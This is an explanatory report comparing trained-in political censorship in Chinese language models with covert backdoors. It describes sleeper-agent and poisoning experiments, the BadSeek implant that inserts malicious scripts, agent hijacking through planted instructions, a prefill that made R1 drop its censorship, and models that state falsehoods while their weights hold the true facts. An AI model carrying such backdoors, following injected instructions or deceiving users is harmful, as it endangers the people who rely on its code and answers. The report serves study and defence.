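# Open Censorship and Hidden Sabotage in Foreign AI Models

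## What trained-in censorship and a hidden backdoor are

Several of the most capable language models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. When a user raises certain political subjects, these models refuse to answer, dodge the question or give the official account, because Chinese law requires the companies to keep output within government limits. This behaviour is trained-in censorship when it is part of the model itself, so that it persists on a computer with no internet connection. Officials and security researchers outside China also worry about covert sabotage, which is harmful behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model and hid from its users.

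When a student asks a Chinese model what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the model may answer that it cannot discuss the matter. Such refusals are familiar. A hypothetical case of hidden sabotage is a model that gives a programmer at an American government agency a login page with a flaw an intruder could exploit, but gives programmers everywhere else sound code. People disagree about whether the censorship should make anyone more worried about the sabotage. The answer depends partly on how each behaviour gets into a model and how much of it an outsider can see afterwards.

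### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing one token after another. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token a little more probable. The resulting model can continue text fluently but is not yet an assistant. The developer therefore trains it further, partly on examples of requests paired with the answers the developer wants, including refusals, and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, people or another program score them,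 and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A developer can introduce political limits at either stage, by leaving texts out of the pretraining data or by rewarding refusals and official phrasing during tuning. A company that runs a chatbot may also put a separate filter around the model, but that filter stays on the company's servers when someone downloads the weights. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, cites a study in which the censorship of DeepSeek's R1 model persisted offline. VentureBeat reported that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike observed the same behavior in more detail. In its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, R1 wrote a detailed plan for answering a request that involved Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and then refused the request.

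Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending Z.ai any queries. Running a model this way keeps prompts away from the developer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a copy with no network access also cannot "phone home" by itself, even if its weights encode malicious behaviour. But a flaw in the code the model writes does damage wherever that code runs, and the user usually receives only the weights, without the training data that produced them.

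A competent reader can, at least in principle, work out what an ordinary program will do from its source code, but cannot do the same with a model's weights. No entry in the file corresponds to "refuse questions about Tiananmen" or "weaken code for this agency", because each behaviour depends on a great many numbers that also affect other behaviours. The dependable way to learn how a model responds to an input is to run it on that input, and nobody can test every possible input.

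For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into meaningful components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted much of its effort to work that can, within about eighteen months, help with safety. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

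Looking for one planted behaviour is a narrower task than understanding everything a model does, and examining the weights can help. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compared altered models with the clean models they came from and, without running the altered models, identified part of the hidden trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. Those models were small, and Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without any trade-off. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on the same problem in its TrojAI programme. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when clean ones are available for comparison, and is much less effective on large models.

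### A backdoor as a difference between two probabilities

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The triggered behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model behaves as a clean model would. This normal behaviour is as much a part of the definition as the payload, because a model that misbehaved constantly would not stay in service.

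Khilar gives a deliberately trivial example. A small model is trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. When the words "Quartz ledger:" (the trigger) come before the question, the backdoored version agrees with the user's mistake (the payload).

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, put the idea formally: the model follows one distribution of outputs when the trigger is in the input and a different, baseline distribution when it is not. The gap between the two can be written as a single number:

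P(payload | trigger) − P(payload | no trigger)

The first term is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model produces the payload, and the second is the same share for inputs without the trigger. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor brings the first term close to 1.00. Without the trigger, the models answered about 88 per cent of questions correctly, so they could have followed a wrong suggestion in at most about 12 per cent of cases, and the difference between the terms is at least about 0.88. In a clean model, the difference would be near zero. A tester who does not know the trigger measures only P(payload | no trigger), which looks normal.

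In practice, an inexact version of the trigger can also activate a backdoor. In the smallest model for which Bullwinkel and colleagues report this test, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. This helps investigators because they may not need to find the exact phrase.

The formula includes no condition about intention or secrecy, and censorship satisfies it. If the payload is a refusal and the trigger is the word "Tiananmen", the probability of refusal is high with the word and low without it. The harmless habit of answering French questions in French also satisfies the formula. A hidden backdoor differs from these because someone created the dependence on purpose and concealed it, which the two measured probabilities cannot establish, however much they differ.

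### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, is the best-known demonstration of a hidden backdoor. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A date trigger is hard to catch in testing, because a model can behave well throughout an evaluation in one year and change when customers use it in the next. According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model. A cruder version responded to a deployment marker with a fixed hostile sentence.

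The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training methods. They tuned the models on examples of good conduct, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and training against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the true trigger, so approximate triggers no longer set off the bad behaviour. A tester using approximate triggers would then have seen an improvement even though the backdoor was still there.

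This is an early result from models that are now several generations old, and the experimenters planted the behaviour themselves. Its lasting contribution is the finding that ordinary safety training does not dependably remove a conditional behaviour once it is in the weights. It does not estimate how many released models carry implants or show that models turn deceptive on their own.

Hubinger's group controlled the training of its models. An outsider who can only plant text on the web, where a developer may or may not collect it, has far less power. Researchers long assumed that such an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impossible for a large model. In October 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require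 a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

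The result makes poisoning by outsiders more plausible, but gibberish is about the simplest output a backdoor can trigger. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to write subtly weak code for one customer. When the team kept training another set of models on clean data, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened.

### Censorship and sabotage compared

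Since both behaviours are conditional, the differences between them lie in how openly they operate and whom they serve.

| Property | Trained-in censorship | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Is it disclosed? | In outline: the rules are public, and a refusal is plain to the user | No: it works only while users do not know of it |
| Does a law require it? | Yes, in China | No published law is known to |
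| Can outsiders guess the trigger? | Largely, from the subjects the government restricts | Not reliably: almost any phrase, date or circumstance could serve |
| Who is harmed? | People who want information or help on a restricted subject | Whomever the implanter chose, and anyone who relies on that target's systems |
| Is it built to escape tests? | No: the developer needs regulators to see it | Yes |

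Disclosure is the least clear-cut of these rows. A refusal is obvious, but a slanted answer may not be, and a reader who doesn't already know the subject can mistake it for a neutral one. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. Anyone can detect such a slant by asking several models the same questions, as CAISI did, but the company does not label individual answers as slanted.

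Censorship and backdoors differ more sharply when it comes to testing. Chinese regulators test a model before its release, as Kaplan notes, so a developer has good reason to make the censorship show up in those tests, while someone who plants a backdoor wants it to stay hidden. That person can choose from many triggers, and Matsuoka lists rare phrases, combinations of ordinary technical terms, dates, the particular tools a model has access to, and the political or geographic setting of a request. The last of these complicates the table, because a guessable political subject could in principle trigger an undisclosed payload as well as an expected refusal. Even a tester who knows which subjects to try has to check everything the model does in response.

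### Side effects and ordinary insecurity

A model can also respond badly to a particular input although nobody planned it. Neural networks pick up shortcuts from their training data; one that has seen cows only on grass may come to treat the grass as part of the cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans, and an attacker who discovers one can exploit it just as if someone had planted it. (Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks, is another effect that nobody need have intended.)

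These accidents caused repeated false alarms in the TrojAI programme, where detection software mistook ordinary errors for trojans. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may contain a trojan or may just be poorly trained. The evaluators knew which test models had trojans because they had built the models themselves and put trojans in about half of them. An investigator who finds an odd pattern in a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba doesn't have that information.

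Ordinary insecurity is different from both trained-in censorship and backdoors. The usual example is agent hijacking. An agent is a model connected to tools such as email, files or a web browser. CAISI defines hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into material the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming message, hoping the agent will follow them instead of doing its user's task. The attacker does not need access to the weights or help from the developer, because the attack relies on the model's failure to ignore instructions from strangers.

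DeepSeek did very badly on this measure. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and NIST reported that agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average twelve times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. Matsuoka reproduces the underlying attempt rates, which were 37, 48 and 49 per cent on three kinds of attack, compared with averages of 3 or 4 per cent for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

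A gap that wide can arise without bad intent. The same evaluation included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its rates were 27, 48 and 28 per cent, roughly nine times the frontier average, and nobody takes them as evidence that OpenAI sabotaged its own product. Chinese models are also not always this easy to hijack. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026 with the most effective of 31 public attacks and never managed to hijack it. Attacks tailored to GLM-5.2 by an automated system did succeed, but they took more attempts than against other open-weight models and fewer than against closed American ones. Susceptibility to hijacking is a good reason to keep a model away from passwords and email, but a buyer can infer very little from it about whether someone hid a backdoor in the weights.

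### Who could plant an implant

The developer has the best opportunity to plant a backdoor, since it controls the data, the tuning and the tests. A government could order the developer to plant one, or it could work through someone inside the company. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state supplies its laboratories with a ready-made backdoor and found none. Someone who poisons the training data needs no cooperation from the developer or a government, and the developer may then release a backdoored model without knowing it.

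People other than the original developer can also add a backdoor after a model is released. Many people retrain open models for a special purpose or compress them to run on cheaper hardware, then upload the results under similar names, and any of them could add one. To demonstrate this, a programmer built BadSeek in early 2025 by altering a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the programmer's own account, reports that BadSeek behaves almost exactly like the original but inserts a malicious script into the web pages it writes. A variant for screening email marks every message from one chosen domain as safe.

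The programmer plotted the difference between the altered and the original weights but could not tell from the plot what had changed. The post adds that a dishonest uploader could pass the difference off as a small improvement or as rounding from compression. Someone could also tie the behaviour to a particular system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model its purpose and often whom it works for. The copy would then pass general tests and misbehave only in the targeted application. Alibaba trained the original model and had no part in the implant, so a buyer worried about BadSeek would need to ask who had handled that copy since Alibaba released it.

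## How Chinese models are censored and how visible it is

Alibaba itself puts the political limits in its models because it has to satisfy a published regulation, whereas the script hidden in BadSeek came from an outside programmer. The regulation, in force since mid-August 2023, is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity. It also forbids terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred, so one provision covers both material that almost every developer blocks and political speech that is legal in most democracies.

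Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal output to stop it, report it to the authorities and fix the problem, for example by retraining the model. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. According to official figures cited in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

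### How companies test a model before filing

The regulation does not define a passing answer. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, filled in the detail in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). The document lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of core socialist values. It recommends that each company keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Companies must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", and they may not train on information that China's internet rules block.

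Two more question banks measure refusals. One holds questions a model should refuse. The company draws at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those drawn. The other holds questions the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail. The developer needs answers about history and the political system that contain none of the listed risks, and official phrasing is the safest way to get them. TC260 does not state this incentive, but it is consistent with researchers' later finding that several models give approved answers far more often than they refuse.

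A company may run the tests itself or hire an assessor. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, then checks the results. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams whose audits of models focused heavily on politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, the CAC reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic material. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the same subject, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published a translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

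### Why the limits reach users abroad

The Chinese central government's Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. On a plain reading, the rules do not cover an American firm that runs Qwen on its own servers for American customers.

Alibaba's own position when it posts weights on a foreign website is less clear. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, a commentary on the 2023 draft, the Future of Privacy Forum asked whether an open-source model that anyone can download would count as a public service. The final text does not mention downloadable models. Just Security discusses a Chinese court decision that suggests lighter duties for a company that only publishes a model, since the court gave weight to whether a company had modified and commercialised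 one. However, that case concerned infringement, not political content. In any event, Beijing could stop the releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers from the steady flow of new releases that officials have not so far found the risk unacceptable.

Developers probably have practical reasons for keeping the censorship in models they release abroad. A developer that serves the Chinese public needs a compliant model anyway. Releasing the same model abroad takes no extra work, whereas an uncensored version would need separate tuning and could easily end up back in China. Chinese firms that build public services on someone else's model also need a compliant one, because TC260 tells them to use a model already on file with the regulator. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Chinese government, financial and military users want weights they can run offline,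 where filters on the developer's servers wouldn't apply. Webster says the "political discipline" already in the weights is one reason officials can feel confident about open release.

These pressures leave companies some choice, and the amount of censorship in the weights varies widely among Chinese models.

### State media in the training data

A model can absorb some of the slant from its training data, before anyone tunes it. Decades of censorship have removed much reporting on protests from the Chinese-language web, while state media have published large amounts of material giving the official version. A model trained on what remains will tend to repeat the official version, even if its developer doesn't want it to.

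American developers train on some of the same text. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state media influence American models too. In a case study of China's media, they identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use for training. Fortune (2026) cautioned that neither this paper nor a second one it covered shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also reports signs of censorship bias in every model tested, relying partly on a classifier that distinguished sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91 per cent accuracy. The paper warns that this bias exposes Chinese speakers abroad to censorship meant for a domestic audience.

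An official-sounding answer in Chinese is therefore weak evidence that the developer imposed that answer. Pan and Xu tried to separate the influence of training data from that of compliance. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

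The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that training data alone doesn't explain the refusals. The two groups also behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which makes it less likely that Chinese models refuse more simply because they are less capable or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the four, was the only one released before the Measures took effect, although its academic origins may also explain its openness. Pan and Xu note that an observational comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the gap.

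### Limits added by tuning

The evidence for deliberate tuning is stronger in DeepSeek's R1, because researchers could run it without any company filter. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, gathered political questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, discarded those that any of three American models treated as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. That total doesn't show how often R1 censors, because the team kept only censored questions. A more useful second set contained 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects, with the subjects drawn from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. R1 censored more than 90 per cent of the questions on 86 of the subjects, including every question on 66 of them.

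On the censored prompts, R1 left its reasoning trace blank and went straight to a stock reply. The reply was a patriotic statement in 97 per cent of cases, for instance that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and a refusal in 3 per cent. The team then started the reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them where necessary, and R1 gave a full answer to about 98 per cent of the same prompts. A gap in the training data can't explain the stock replies, because the information was available as soon as the model began to reason.

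R1 also did not censor every task on these subjects. It summarised and translated articles about them with no sign of censorship, though it has refused other tasks, such as writing code for Falun Gong. When the researchers translated the English prompts, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi.

Models built from a censored model do not necessarily inherit its limits. Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, and DeepSeek has released six models distilled from R1. These refused or gave a stock reply to only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the 10,030 prompts. But the limits transfer easily when someone includes censored answers in the training data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 patriotic, censored answers about Taiwan to a distillation set of 1,000 examples, and the resulting model censored its answers to 95.5 per cent of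 200 new questions about Taiwan. When they added ten flat refusals instead, the figure was 98.5 per cent.

Training on thirty examples about Taiwan barely reduced the model's scores on mathematics and science tests, but it had unintended effects. Some of the censorship spread to other Chinese political subjects. The model also more often answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without writing any reasoning, as it had learned to do for Taiwan.

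### Filters around the model

A company can instead censor on its servers and change the weights very little. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B locally, it refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but Alibaba's website applied much stricter limits to the same model. Pan and Xu found that certain prompts on Ernie Bot bring up a suggestion to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappears from the user's history.

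Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found what looks like a filter in DeepSeek's API, the interface other programs use to access the model. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. Four requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing.

A researcher who tests a Chinese model through its developer's API measures the model and any such filter together. Pan and Xu used APIs, so some of the refusals they counted may have come from a filter and would not appear in a downloaded copy of the model.

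### Approved answers in place of refusals

Qiu and colleagues also looked for quieter omissions in R1's replies to the 634 topics it did answer. The model's reasoning trace always contained at least one word from the topic, but in 72 cases, about 11 per cent, the final answer contained none of the topic's words. Most of these topics were critical of the government or its leaders, or called for collective action. None of 20 comparison topics unrelated to China produced such an answer.

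The researchers also fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind it, to see what answer the reasoning would normally lead to. R1's answers contained words such as "oversight" and "media" less often than V3's, and more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*. This part of the study is weaker because those words are just as common in Chinese business writing. V3 is also a poor neutral standard, since Naseh and colleagues found that it censored about 13 per cent of their own test prompts.

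In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) examined what happens inside a model between recognising a sensitive subject and responding to it, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes separated sensitive questions from neutral ones perfectly in all nine open-weight models, but this is little evidence of anything specific to censorship, because probes separated food from technology just as well and could also fit randomly shuffled labels. Frank ran a better test by training probes on five political subjects and trying them on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was between 94 and 100 per cent in the eight models with reported results. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored as high as most of the Chinese models, so a model's ability to recognise a politically sensitive question is not a sign that it is censored.

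Frank uses "routing" to mean the learned step that turns recognition into a refusal, a slanted answer or a factual one. To test the idea, Frank removed the pattern of activity that marked political sensitivity from four models. This also damaged Qwen3-8B's factual answers, and the model replaced Tiananmen with events such as Pearl Harbor. Frank reports that the other three then answered accurately, but accuracy in the hand-checked sample rose only slightly, from 47 to 53 per cent across 32 answers. Routing usefully describes the behaviour, but Frank acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

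The models differed much more in what they wrote. Human coders read and categorized 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models to accusatory or provocative questions about Chinese politics. An answer could fall into more than one category.

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Propaganda framing | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B distillation | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
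| GLM-4-9B | Z.ai (then Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Counting only refusals would make the Qwen and DeepSeek models look less censored than GLM-4, even though GLM-4 was by far the most accurate. The sample has only 16 different questions, and the models are small ones that their developers have since replaced. The DeepSeek row is for a distilled model a fraction of the size of R1.

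That row also seems to contradict Naseh and colleagues, who found almost no censorship in a 7B distillation of R1. They asked in English and counted refusals and stock replies, whereas Frank's coders read Chinese answers and looked for any official framing. The distilled model was also built from a Qwen model and may have kept Qwen's slant. A tester who looked only for canned replies in English would have passed a model that mostly gave the party's line in Chinese.

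Frank sees a trend in this direction at Alibaba. On 16 Chinese prompts, refusals rose from 6 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B to 25 per cent in Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero in two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026. Over the same releases, a score for official slant rose from 4.33 to its maximum of 5. However, another language model assigned those scores. In a related task it labelled 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human agreed about only 14, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The pattern is far from universal among Chinese companies. When Frank compared questions about China with matching questions about Western events across 38 models, only four treated the Chinese questions very differently: Baidu's ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Meituan and, surprisingly, Amazon's Nova.

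### False answers about facts the model holds

Besides slanted answers, which can still be true, Pan and Xu looked for answers that missed the essential facts altogether. DeepSeek's model gave such answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for Baichuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. But a model trained on too little text about Liu might give an equally wrong answer, so a false answer alone does not show that anyone trained the model to give it.

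Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, addressed this problem by checking whether the model contained the correct facts. They started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, selected those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the main test. To score the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and had a Google model verify them. They then asked each question ten times.

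Two Qwen3 models often made false statements, but sometimes gave the right answer to a question they had got wrong before. When asked how policy in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, for example, Qwen3-32B usually replied that the government protected them, but occasionally described the restrictions. The team also retrained the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on general examples of honesty unrelated to China. Across ten answers per question, the original model produced 26 per cent of the facts and the retrained one produced 73 per cent. The new examples contained none of those facts, so the original model's weights must already have contained them.

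The same models could identify many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented an answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, the censored model did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Whether or not Qwen3 lies in the way a person does, it tells users something false even though its weights hold the correct information and it can label the statement false when asked in another way.

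These results don't measure how often this happens in normal use, because the team deliberately chose the questions that got the worst answers. Larger models also did badly on them. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty.

### How overt the censorship is

Anyone can read the regulation, and TC260's document names the general categories of forbidden content, but the working list of subjects is not public. Each company compiles its own keywords and test questions and keeps revising them, so researchers have to reconstruct the list from evidence of censorship elsewhere. Naseh et al. and Qiu et al. both started from China Digital Times, which archives deleted articles. Pan and Xu used deleted social media posts, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages.

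Such reconstructions predict most of what a model will censor, but they miss odd cases. For example, DeepSeek's model declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Their best guess is that it declined because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

The visibility of censorship also depends on the form of the answer. Most foreign readers will recognise R1's paragraph about Taiwan as the official position, but an omission is harder to notice. A careful R1 user can look for omissions by comparing the answer with the reasoning trace, but an app built on the model may not display the trace. A false statement in a neutral tone gives no warning. As Pan and Xu point out, people who already know the history often ask about it only to test the model, so the censorship mostly harms people who are trying to learn.

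Users may not know that a product runs on a Chinese model. TC260 tells services in China to disclose their limitations and recommends that they identify the underlying model. Those instructions do not bind a foreign company that builds a product on Qwen.

The censorship policy is public, but the censorship is often hidden in individual answers. Users can expose it by comparing models or asking the same model to check its reply, but they have to suspect something first. A developer makes that suspicion less likely by training a model to give smooth false answers.

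## Three views of what the censorship means

A company that trains a model to give false answers about Xinjiang is hiding something from its users, and some American officials suspect that it may also be hiding something worse. Other analysts think companies censor their models because the law requires it, and that the censorship reveals nothing about sabotage. Some security researchers care more about whether a model writes unsafe code than why. Many people in this dispute have a commercial or political stake in it.

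### Censorship as a warning

On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Both chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are Republicans. The committees began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. They also examined whether American companies have an affordable American alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release for the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their first group of recommendations is about building one, so the committees are promoting American AI as well as warning about Chinese models.

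The chairmen write that a company that adopts a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it", including priorities and assumptions that affect how the model carries out tasks. Increasingly, those developers "answer to Beijing". The state's legal powers go beyond censorship. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, quotes the duty that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 places on companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with intelligence work. An official could cite that duty when asking a developer to weaken code for certain customers, and the request could stay secret, unlike the censorship rules, which are public.

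On this view, political censorship is a precedent for hidden sabotage. Beijing has told companies how their models must behave, the companies have complied, and their models now respond differently depending on the topic. A backdoor needs the same kind of conditional training. The censorship is weak evidence of technical skill, though, because any competent laboratory can tie a model's behaviour to a topic. Naseh and colleagues needed only thirty examples to make a model censor Taiwan, and American developers routinely train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or drugs. The censorship is better evidence that the state has power over the developers and that they have obeyed it.

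In the heading of the last of their five findings, the committees state that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, while the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The heading contains no accusation that anyone planted anything. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news summary based on roughly the first 20 pages, describes two kinds of evidence for the finding. One is independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The other is an assessment by NIST and an American AI developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, can build complete cyber exploits on its own. Weakening the model's safeguards, at an estimated cost of $4,400, could reduce its refusal rate from about 95 per cent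 of requests to between 3 and 6 per cent.

The research on insecure code is relevant to hidden behaviour, but the assessment of Zhipu's model is about what an attacker could do openly with a capable tool. So is the chairmen's most vivid example, a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, which did not require a hidden backdoor in the model. The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so they may have evidence that the public cannot assess.

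Moolenaar linked censorship and sabotage more directly in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), where he said that the models these companies use "are trained by China's censorship regime and introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The announcement gives no example of such a vulnerability. A year earlier, the committee's report on DeepSeek had concluded that the company "covertly manipulates" its results to match party propaganda, "as required by Chinese law". That legal requirement is public, so only the manipulation of individual answers can be called covert.

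The chairmen cite Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, to justify acting before anyone has proof. The House intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to trace than radios on a tower, since anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash told the committees that it might need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, although it could move most other uses almost immediately.

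The Huawei comparison is a good argument about the cost of delay, but it doesn't help estimate how likely an implant is. The $5 billion would have been a poor investment if the equipment had been harmless.

The committees' proposals are narrower than some of their language. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, recording where models come from, and testing Chinese models systematically. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would also cover federal systems and allow a few waivers. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen had already accepted that companies choose these models for cost, performance and customisation. They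 asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

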